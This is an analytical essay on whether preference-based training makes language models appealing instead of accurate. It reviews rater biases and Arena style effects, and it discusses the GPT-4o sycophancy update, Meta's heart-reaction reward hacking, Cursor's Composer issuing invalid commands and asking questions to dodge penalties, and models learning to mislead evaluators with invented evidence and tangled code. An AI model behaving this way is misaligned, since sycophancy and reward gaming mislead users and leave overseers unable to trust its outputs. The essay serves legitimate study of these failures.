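In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers and experts rate answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. A rater can see at a glance that an answer is short, but has to know or look up the facts to see that it is false.

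Developers often check the quality of ratings by measuring how much raters agree, but this doesn't catch biases that raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions can create such a bias if they affect many raters in the same way. Measuring agreement would also miss the bias caused by a confident tone that misleads most readers.

### Length and formatting

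Chatbot Arena's leaderboard provides far more votes than any laboratory study. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to remove the influence of length and markdown, the simple code that produces headings, lists and bold text. The usual approach is to add style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(s_A-s_B+\gamma\,(z_A-z_B)\big)$$

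Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z_A$ and $z_B$ measure the style of their answers, and $\gamma$ is the effect of style on votes. If $\gamma$ were 0.25 and two equally strong models gave answers that differed by one unit of length, the longer answer would win 56% of the time. Fitting $\gamma$ alongside the strengths estimates how the models would rank if they all wrote in the same style.

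Adjusting for length and markdown changed the ranking, which Li and colleagues offered as an explanation for why GPT-4o-mini had ranked so high and Claude lower than many users expected. *WorldPM* (2025) adjusted for each separately when testing models of human preference, and found that length seems to matter more.

Newer data suggest that formatting has a modest influence on votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,113 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a French arena, and found that bold text had the strongest link with winning. Adjusting for formatting produced a statistically significant change in the ratings of 87 models, but the overall order was stable, with a correlation of 0.985 between the ratings before and after. In a blog post, Andy Liu (2026) tried to predict about 140,000 Chatbot Arena votes from style alone. The predictions ranked a winner above a loser 65.6% of the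 time, compared with 50% for guessing, and style explained only about 4% of the variation in votes.

These analyses can't show whether users prefer longer answers for their length or their quality, because a longer answer may contain more of what the user needs. Arena warns that its later adjustment for emoji and positive tone has the same problem, because positive answers might also be better. The votes also don't record whether the winning answer was correct.

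*Judging the Judges* (2026) ran a cleaner test, showing two people markdown and plain-prose versions side by side, using 30 pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, give or take 13 percentage points, but the sample is too small to show whether people prefer either format. Four of five language-model judges chose markdown 17 to 40 points more often than the people did.

### How often programmers choose the correct program

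When raters compare programs, researchers can check their choices against a test suite. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, built 660 pairs in which one program was correct and the other had failed a demanding set of tests. Three developers from a team of 18 judged each pair, and 95% of the team had more than two years' programming experience. The developers' majority vote was 84.9% accurate.

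That score gives half a point for each pair the developers couldn't choose between. Without the half-points, the score implies that they chose the correct program in about 75% of pairs, the wrong one in about 6%, and neither in about 19%. When they chose, they were right about 93% of the time. If a reward model learned an 85% preference for correct programs and applied it uniformly, it would score them about 1.7 points higher than incorrect ones, and training would raise accuracy.

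This is strong evidence that preference data carry some information about correctness, but it comes from favourable conditions. The developers knew they were looking for the correct program, whereas a rater in ordinary preference tuning usually picks the answer that seems better overall. The benchmark also strips comments out of the programs by default, which removes one way for a wrong program to look trustworthy. When Liu and colleagues left the comments in, two preference models trained on comment-free code picked the correct program less often, falling from 63.0% to 59.1% and from 59.5% to 53.3%. The team suspects that good-looking comments can make faulty code more convincing, as the comments on every step of Program B would.

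Programmers may also value a program that they know is wrong. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022) showed 49 professional programmers model-written solutions to HumanEval problems next to the correct solution. The programmers rated 75 of the 77 programs that passed the tests (97%) as at least "somewhat useful", along with 90 of the 213 that failed (42%).

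Rated usefulness correlated more strongly with the effort needed to repair the program (0.94) than with whether it passed the tests (0.62). These ratings were sensible, because a nearly correct program can save a programmer time, but a reward built on them would give substantial credit to code that doesn't work. The 42% is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, because the team deliberately included many failed programs that closely resembled the correct solution.

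### What else programmers want from code

Style requests can explain some of the difference between human votes and test results. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) added instructions, such as a maximum line length or a documentation format, to two sets of programming problems. It measured how often 31 models passed the tests and how often they followed the instructions, then compared both rates with the models' ratings on Arena's coding leaderboard, which draws on more than 800,000 votes.

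A weighted mix of instruction-following and passing the tests matched the ratings better than either measure alone. On everyday programming tasks, the best mix gave instruction-following a weight of 40% for matching the ratings themselves and 70% for matching their order. On contest problems, passing the tests was the better single predictor. The team chose the weight that fitted best, which guaranteed the mix some advantage, but they report a clear margin. The comparison covers whole models, so it can't show how often voters picked a working program over a broken one.

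Most of these preferences are legitimate, and a program can check whether a line is too long as easily as it can run a test. But they can compete with correctness. Giving a model five such instructions at once lowered pass@1 by an average of about 6–7% of its original value. Other preferences are harder to check. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, had 73 experts rate about 3,000 pairs of Python snippets that differed in complexity, commenting, modularity or readability. Language models often preferred one style when they read a description of it and the opposite style when they saw the code. They also gave more extreme ratings than the experts did, so they would be poor substitutes for human raters here.

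Whether programmers accept a suggestion while working may be an even weaker sign of its correctness. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 participants 35 minutes of programming tasks, with help from one of several models or with none. Participants using the larger of two CodeLlama models finished a task about 64 seconds faster than those without help, while those with the smaller one took about 10 seconds longer. Yet participants accepted only 5% of the larger model's autocomplete suggestions, compared with 9% of the smaller model's.

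Mozannar and colleagues found no reliable link between signs of programmers' preference, such as how often they accepted suggestions, and their performance. The larger CodeLlama model saved programmers time, but they accepted its suggestions less often than the smaller model's. They complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code and that its chat replies were slow. Neither the time saved nor the difference in acceptance was statistically significant, so this reversal could be chance. The study also measured speed, which a suggestion can improve without being correct as it stands.

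### Running the code and taking more time

Letting raters run both programs should help them see which one works. For *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built an arena where users can run the two programs, edit them and click through the resulting web pages or games before voting. They collected more than 14,000 conversations and kept 4,731 votes, leaving out conversations in which no code had run.

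That filter makes sense for a leaderboard, but it leaves no group of people who voted without running the code for comparison. Zhuo and colleagues report that most language-model judges predicted the human votes better when they also saw the results of running the programs. The people had seen those results too, so this doesn't show that running the code made their votes more accurate. Running a program also shows only what it does on the inputs someone tries. A person who ran program C on only positive numbers would see nothing wrong.

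Another remedy is to give raters more time. Developers in the study by Liu and colleagues spent an average of 6.8 minutes each on a correctness comparison, so a three-person verdict took about 20 minutes of their combined time. Collecting one such verdict for each of the 33,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model would take about 11,000 hours. Liu and colleagues put the average cost at $6.10 per comparison, assuming California's minimum wage, which is well below what experienced developers earn.

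Their result shows that careful developers can do well, but it doesn't show how much the extra time helped, because no second group judged the same pairs in a hurry. Hosking and colleagues expect precise instructions, worked examples and training to reduce some of the errors they found among crowdworkers. Liu and colleagues cite CriticGPT, a model that points out bugs to raters, as a way to get more precise feedback.

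Extra time helps raters less when they lack the relevant expertise. The same developers spent about nine minutes on each efficiency or security comparison. They called 74% of the security pairs equally secure, although an automated analyser had found a vulnerability in one program of each pair.

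## Deployed systems trained on user approval

Paid raters are expensive, but users of a popular product give free feedback whenever they rate a reply, add a heart or accept a line of code. OpenAI, Meta, GitHub and the code editor company Cursor have all described what happened when they optimised for such signals. However, they chose what to disclose and often changed several things at once.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

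On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were then using each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours.

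In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May, it gave a more specific explanation. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. It had also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

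A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that the primary reward scores a correction 0.2 points above an agreeing reply, while users' ratings favour the agreeing reply by 0.6. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the primary reward has weight $1-w$, the correction leads by

$$0.2\,(1-w)-0.6\,w=0.2-0.8\,w$$

The correction earns the higher total reward as long as the ratings count for less than 25% of the total. Above that, light training would make the model more sycophantic, although the primary reward still favours corrections. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI has not published how it weighted the rewards.

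Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally produced good results. In an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the release process did not test for it. The company launched the update despite the testers' doubts because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

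The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. If users tend to approve of agreeable replies, a model trained on their approval will also do well in a test that measures approval.

OpenAI published no accuracy figures for the update, so the documented changes are in the model's manner and how readily it agrees with users. The model did well on offline tests, so a large loss of accuracy in mathematics or coding is unlikely. But ordinary math and coding tests don't measure whether a model gives in to mistaken users, because the questions don't usually contain a user's false belief.

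The contribution of the thumbs ratings is also uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report training a version with every change except the new reward. It is also unclear how new such a reward was, since the first account describes learning from thumbs ratings as part of how OpenAI normally shapes its models. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher and a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, took the second account to mean that OpenAI had not done this before. In a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Lowe called any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

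After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as hallucination, deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It planned to revise how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts for more, but it did not promise to stop training on user ratings.

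### Heart reactions at Meta

Meta ran the kind of comparison that OpenAI's accounts lack. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on one reward. That reward came from a model that predicted whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would give a reply a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. The other two rewards, for helpfulness and safety, came from paid annotators' choices and had the same weights in every version. Han and colleagues then randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

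| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts from users, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score, compared with baseline | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users give hearts to about one reply in a thousand, so the 28% gain amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The replies became more cheerful but hardly changed in length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

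The "bye" figures come from reward hacking. People often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned this correlation, but a goodbye usually follows a satisfying conversation and does little to make it satisfying. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The aggressive version sometimes ended conversations for no reason and repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

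The helpfulness scores come from the annotators' reward model, so they don't measure accuracy. They also don't show that the aggressive version became less helpful than it was before this training, because the baseline had also been trained for helpfulness. Han and colleagues attribute the drop to the limited amount of optimisation available, since optimising for hearts leaves less for everything else. Even so, users gave more hearts to a model that the annotators' reward model rated as less helpful. In their introduction, Han and colleagues describe a gain of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop.

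Han and colleagues' results also suggest that OpenAI's plan to emphasise long-term satisfaction may be difficult to carry out. They chose hearts partly because people who gave them more often on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in the second week. The model still learned to say goodbye too often. Training on retention directly is harder, because whether someone comes back next week depends on much more than any single reply.

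### A reward for personality

In 2026, OpenAI described another side effect of rewarding a style of speech. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the increase to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, where a reward had accidentally favoured metaphors about mythical creatures. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so on average they mentioned goblins almost 80 times as often as other replies did. Further training spread the pattern to ChatGPT's other styles.

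OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and the model used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. The reward was for style and did not come from users' votes, and the figures count words, not errors. Still, the episode shows that a reward meant for one small part of a product can change the rest of it, and that the effect can continue after the feature is removed.

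### Llama 4 on the Arena leaderboard

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, on 5 April 2025. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gave a Chatbot Arena leaderboard score of 1417, but this was for an "experimental chat version", which ranked second. The released model ranked 32nd when the Arena's operators tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

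In a statement reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of its contests, in which it consistently gave longer replies with more formatting and many emoji. Adjusting for length and formatting lowered it only from second to fifth, so most of the gap between the two versions probably comes from something else, such as tone or content. The 30-place gap may also exaggerate the difference in score, because neighbouring models' scores are often very close.

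Selection may have helped as well. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had 27 unreleased models on the Arena in the month before the launch. A developer who tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. To measure the effect of luck, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

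The released Maverick did better on accuracy tests than its Arena rank might suggest. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models the research group was tracking at the time, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis put it ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and slightly behind DeepSeek's V3. Meta's *Llama 4* reports scores of 80.5% on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 43.4% on LiveCodeBench. The independent rankings are a safer guide than Meta's own scores. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as quoted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

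Users therefore responded very differently to two versions of the same model, but Meta's announcement gives only an Arena score for the experimental version. Without that version's scores on accuracy tests, nobody outside Meta can tell whether pleasing voters made it less accurate, more accurate or neither.

A small experiment by Singh and colleagues suggests that the effect on accuracy need not be large. They fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from Arena contests. GPT-4o compared their answers to difficult Arena prompts with those of Llama-3.1-8B. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of these comparisons, and scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% on MMLU. The copy trained on the most Arena data therefore won more than twice as often as the copy trained on none, and its MMLU score was 0.6 points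 lower.

Singh and colleagues see this as overfitting to the leaderboard because the gains did not carry over to general knowledge. The more useful result for the question of accuracy is that general knowledge barely declined. However, the experiment used supervised training rather than reinforcement learning, and a language model as judge instead of the Arena's human voters. Most of the team worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

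### Code suggestions that users accept or reject

A programmer who accepts a suggestion has decided to put it in a real program and may soon run it. That makes acceptance more informative about correctness than a heart or a vote for a chat reply. But acceptance doesn't show that the code works, because people often accept code before running it.

Cursor has trained directly on this signal. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version, which gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

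$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and further suggestions elsewhere in the code. Within two hours, Cursor releases an updated model, collects users' responses and is ready for the next training step.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore barely changed ($0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$), assuming that programmers gave both models about as many chances to make suggestions. The higher acceptance rate seems to come mostly from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected. This spares programmers some distraction, but it doesn't show that the model writes more correct code.

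GitHub saw a similar pattern without using acceptance as the reward. To train Copilot's model for suggesting next edits, it used reinforcement learning with a large language model grading the suggestions, and measured users' acceptance only in A/B tests. In the November release, which also brought shorter prompts and better-filtered data, Copilot showed 24.5% fewer suggestions and the acceptance rate rose by 26.5%. Together, these figures imply that users accepted about 4% fewer suggestions.

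A high acceptance rate can also mislead because a suggestion that saves almost no work, such as a closing bracket, is easy to accept. GitHub explains in *The road to better completions* that it optimised the original Copilot for acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many of the accepted characters stay in the code, and reports that a newer model raised this number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

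Whether programmers keep code is a better sign of its correctness than whether they accept it. A programmer might accept Program B from the earlier example for its tidy comments, then delete it when it gives the wrong total. They would probably keep Program C until someone gave it a negative number and it failed.

GitHub's focus on longer suggestions led an early version of the new Copilot model to pad its code with comments. GitHub calls this reward hacking and now penalises it. The reward covered quality, relevance and helpfulness, but GitHub doesn't say that it came from users, so this isn't evidence that programmers were rewarding comments.

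Cursor has since extended its method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands at a programmer's request. The company turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version every five hours, after checking it for significant losses on offline tests. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that, in an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Composer also responded 10.3% faster, which could itself have made users happier.

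During this training, Composer learned two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so Composer could avoid a negative reward by issuing one on a task it was likely to fail. Composer also began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor started counting invalid commands as failures and, after noticing that Composer was editing less and less, changed the reward for edits. Both behaviours worked because the reward did not penalise leaving work undone, and neither made bad code look good to users.

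Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the judges are real people trying to finish their work, and that a reward that truly captures what users want can only improve the model. Users notice when an agent stops editing, but they are less likely to notice a subtle bug, especially as most of Composer's feedback arrives within an hour of the edit. Cursor published no figures on how often the code was correct before and after this training. It also trains Composer in simulated coding environments, so the results don't show how a coding model would turn out if user approval were its only reward.

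## One training pipeline run with two rewards

Wen and colleagues trained small open models with rewards that imitated hurried human judgement, then repeated the training with a reward for correct answers. After the first training, people approved more of the models' answers, although accuracy stayed about the same. The second training raised accuracy, and people mistook wrong answers for correct ones far less often.

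This is the closest test of the argument that RLHF trades accuracy for appeal, but it has a serious flaw and a design choice the abstract does not mention. In the reading experiments, the training code hid most of the text the questions were about. When three other researchers restored the text and made some other changes, a reward learned from human preferences raised accuracy considerably. In the programming experiment, the "human" reward was a pair of automated tests.

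### Rewards that imitate people

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. They first fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B on 531 example answers, so that it would choose an option and argue for it. They then trained it with PPO in two separate experiments, each with a different reward model. The model for the task-specific reward was trained on 8,525 human verdicts on answers to QuALITY questions, and the model for the general reward was trained on 38,716 votes between pairs of answers on Chatbot Arena.

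For programming, they used APPS, a set of difficult algorithmic problems. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-7B on reference solutions to 2,148 problems, then ran PPO on 2,165. They did not have enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule to imitate one. People in their pilot study had relied on a few simple tests, so the rule gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. They defined the simplest tests as those that the most programs from the starting model passed.

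To check how well the two-test reward imitates human judgment, the team compared it with evaluators' actual verdicts. The correlation was 0.59, slightly below the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. Passing the full set of tests, which measures true correctness, correlated less well with the verdicts, at 0.49.

However, the rule is still a test suite. The programming experiment compares weak tests with thorough ones and doesn't include a reward learned from people's opinions of code. The rule also doesn't measure anything else people notice, such as readability or the tidy comments of Program B in the earlier example.

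The evaluators were more careful than typical raters. For reading, the team hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes per question with the passage on screen. For programming, they hired 10 computer science or electronic engineering students, who had ten minutes per program and could write tests and run the code. Both groups had passed a trial round that screened out people who were careless or blindly agreed with the model. Evaluators did not know which version of a model they were judging, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

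### More approval for the same accuracy

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming, two simplest tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three experiments, and it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. The false positive rates were calculated only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the increase in those rates.

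The first two rows also show roughly where the extra approval went. Approving a wrong answer adds to both the approval rate and the error rate, while approving a correct one adds to the approval rate and reduces the error rate. If $\Delta A$, $\Delta E$ and $\Delta p$ are the changes in approval, error and accuracy, then

$$\Delta(\text{wrong and approved})=\frac{\Delta A+\Delta E-\Delta p}{2},\qquad \Delta(\text{correct and approved})=\frac{\Delta A-\Delta E+\Delta p}{2}$$

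In the programming experiment and the reading experiment with the general reward, nearly all the extra approval went to wrong answers. For programming, if accuracy is treated as constant, wrong answers accounted for about 14 points of the increase and correct answers for about zero. For reading, the figures were about 9.3 and 0.1 points. With the task-specific reward, evaluators approved more wrong answers and somewhat fewer correct ones.

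The scoring partly explains why the 58.5% error rate looks worse than chance. Evaluators chose one of five confidence levels, and the team counted anything up to 50% as a rejection, so an evaluator who answered "unsure" about a correct answer was marked wrong.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the confidence levels are hard to interpret. For programs, they paid \$9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence, \$1 for a wrong one, and \$2 for "unsure". Someone with no idea would therefore earn more by guessing with full confidence, which paid \$5 on average, than by answering "unsure". The same payments applied to both versions of the model, so they cannot easily explain why errors increased after training.

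The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on reading comprehension questions for both versions of the model. On programs, they spent 558 seconds after its training, compared with 540 before, and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety.

### A wrong program that passed its evaluator's tests

One of the programming problems gives at least three points, evenly spaced horizontally, with whole-number heights. The program must decide whether two separate parallel lines can together cover every point, with at least one point on each line.

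The trained model's program answers "Yes" to every list of three points. That is correct unless the three lie on one straight line. For longer lists, it answers "No" whenever the second point is at least as high as the first, which has nothing to do with the problem. Tracing the code by hand on six small inputs gives these results:

| Heights | Correct answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | Yes | Yes |
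| 4, 3, 2, 1 | No | No |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | Yes | **No** |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | Yes | **No** |
| 1, 2, 3 | No | **Yes** |

The third and fourth rows show the same pattern upside down, so their answers should match. Someone who tried only inputs like the first three would see nothing wrong. The real evaluator wrote three tests, and the program passed all of them but only 32.6% of the tests in APPS.

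The starting model's program for the same problem was also wrong, but it passed 58.1% of the APPS tests. It was short and clearly laid out, and the evaluator saw from reading it that it missed a case. The trained model's program was worse, but its errors were harder to catch because its nested conditions were so tangled that the evaluator gave up on following the logic and relied on tests.

In another example, the trained model's program was somewhat better than the starting model's. The problem is to work out how often a driver must change tyres during a winter. The trained model's program simply counts the freezing days and divides by the number of days a set of winter tyres lasts. It passed three of the evaluator's tests, including one that the starting model's program had failed, and 44.7% of the APPS tests, compared with 34.2% for the starting model's program. The evaluator had no way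 of seeing how much was still wrong with it.

Wen and colleagues report that the trained model's wrong programs generally had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. The reward gave no credit for obscurity, so something else must have made the programs harder to read, possibly the limit on their length during training.

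The trained model's success on the evaluators' tests is less surprising, because the team had chosen a reward that resembled those tests. The tests themselves were new to the model, so it had learned more than the answers to particular tests. The theory of weak tests predicts a rise in accuracy here, because every correct program passes the two simplest tests. Accuracy hardly moved, so the model may have found new ways to pass simple tests without solving the problem, or its gains on the training problems may have carried over poorly to new ones.

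In the reading experiments, both versions of the model invented evidence, but evaluators found what the trained version invented more convincing. The trained version supported the wrong answer to a question about open-access journals with detailed economic figures, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The starting model sometimes argued for one option and then ended up defending the other, which made its mistakes easier to spot. After training, its arguments were more consistent.

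A model can mislead evaluators without having any internal record of its errors. Wen and colleagues tried to identify incorrect programs from a model's internal activity, using a method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. On their own model, the method did little better than guessing, possibly because that model had no internal record of the program being wrong. If so, "mislead" describes the effect on evaluators, not an intention.

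### The same pipeline with a reward for correctness

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues describe an experiment in which they changed only the reward. The model was now rewarded in the reading task for choosing the correct option, and in the programming task only if its program passed every APPS test for the problem, an average of 34 tests instead of two. Evaluators then judged the results on 160 of the original 250 questions in each task.

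Accuracy rose in both tasks, while approval rose slightly in one and fell in the other. The false positive rate increased much less than it had under the human-like rewards, and the programmers' confidence became a better predictor of whether a program worked.

This is close to the ideal experiment described earlier, in which two copies of one model differ only in their reward. Forgetting cannot easily explain the contrast, because both copies went through reinforcement learning and only one failed to improve. However, Wen and colleagues do not report stopping both copies at the same KL distance from the starting model, so one may have changed more than the other.

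The reading model trained for correctness chose the right option more often, but many evaluators answered "unsure" because its explanations remained unconvincing. The reward depended only on the chosen option, so a good argument received the same reward as a poor or irrelevant one. Since "unsure" counted as a rejection, evaluators could reject a correct answer because the model had argued for it badly.

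The test suite checks the program itself, which is what the user will run, whereas the reading reward checked one letter and ignored the paragraph around it. If users needed an explanation of how a program works, the code reward would also miss part of what they need, since no test would check the explanation.

### The missing story text

In an ICLR 2026 blog post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll present a strong challenge to the reading results. They had planned to build on the study and began by using its original code to rerun the experiment with the general reward. As in the original study, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell.

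But the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time. Even the starting model that Wen and colleagues released chose option B for 88.5% of questions. Chandna and colleagues looked for the cause and found that the code cut off each story after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it rated 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions as unanswerable from the remaining text.

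The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story, so they could judge only whether the argument sounded right. Inventing a quotation did not lower the model's reward, because the reward model could not check it against the story. The model itself usually lacked the information to answer correctly. Its accuracy before PPO was about 52%, where guessing gives 50%.

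Chandna and colleagues then revised the experiment. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, which meant replacing Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model that can read much longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and changed the instructions to both models. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to 50%.

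This is evidence that a reward learned from human preferences can raise accuracy. But the repaired reward no longer measured preference alone. The reward model's new instructions were to decide whether the answer was correct, and they described a system that marks which quotations really appear in the story. This gave the model far more help in judging correctness than a hurried rater has.

A further run makes the cause less clear. Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but removed most of the story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full text was essential for the large gain. Yet accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, even though the missing text was supposed to have caused that pattern. This sits badly with their statement that the original reward hacking was "entirely due" to the missing information. The newer model or the new instructions must also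 have made a difference, and they lacked the computing time to find out which. (Each run with full stories took eight high-end processors about three days.)

They did not repeat the human evaluations either. Their results show that accuracy can rise under a repaired version of the general reward, but they don't show whether the remaining wrong answers would have become more convincing. They also did not retrain a model with the task-specific reward, although its reward model had the same blind spot.

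Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the critique that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model. The aim was to imitate weak supervision, since people under time pressure cannot read a long article to check every answer. They also say they never instructed the model to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so. They add that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may face the same problem.

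The reply explains why a judge might not see the whole story, but not why the model being trained shouldn't see it, since a chatbot can read a document even when its rater lacks the time. Chandna and colleagues also point out that in the earlier work Wen and colleagues cite as a precedent, judges who lacked the full text had other help, such as verified quotations or a debate between two models. The published paper mentions neither the shortened stories nor the withheld text, and describes its methods as standard practice. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the critique objects that readers, including researchers who cited the paper, took the set-up to be natural rather than a deliberately flawed model.

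In the original study, accuracy on the reading questions rose when Wen and colleagues rewarded the correct option, which counts against the strongest form of the critique. If that run used the same shortened stories, the model must have found useful clues in the openings or in the options themselves. GPT-4o had been asked whether the shortened text settled the answer unambiguously, and a model can beat chance with weaker evidence. The missing text made it much harder for the model to learn to answer accurately, but probably not impossible.

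The reading experiments therefore support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Training with a reward that isn't checked against the facts can teach a model to argue more persuasively for wrong answers, and people with only three minutes to judge those answers will often believe them. The experiments provide little evidence about RLHF in which both the model and the reward model can see the relevant text.

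### How strong is the programming result?

Missing text affected the programming experiment less. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off problem descriptions after 384 tokens, which shortened roughly 30% of them. The missing text may include a condition the model needs to solve the problem. Programs had the same limit, which may have encouraged the model to write dense code to stay within it. That could explain some of the lost readability.

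Chandna and colleagues say they would be "somewhat surprised" if these limits explained most of the effect on evaluators, but they did not retrain the programming model to check. If both training runs used the same settings, the limits also can't easily explain why the two rewards led to different results.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the size of the effect suggests. Nine of the ten programmers made more errors after the model's training than before. A test of whether the average increase could be due to chance gave a p-value of 0.049, just under the conventional limit of 0.05, compared with 0.003 for both reading experiments. With only ten programmers, a different result from one of them could have raised the programming p-value above 0.05.

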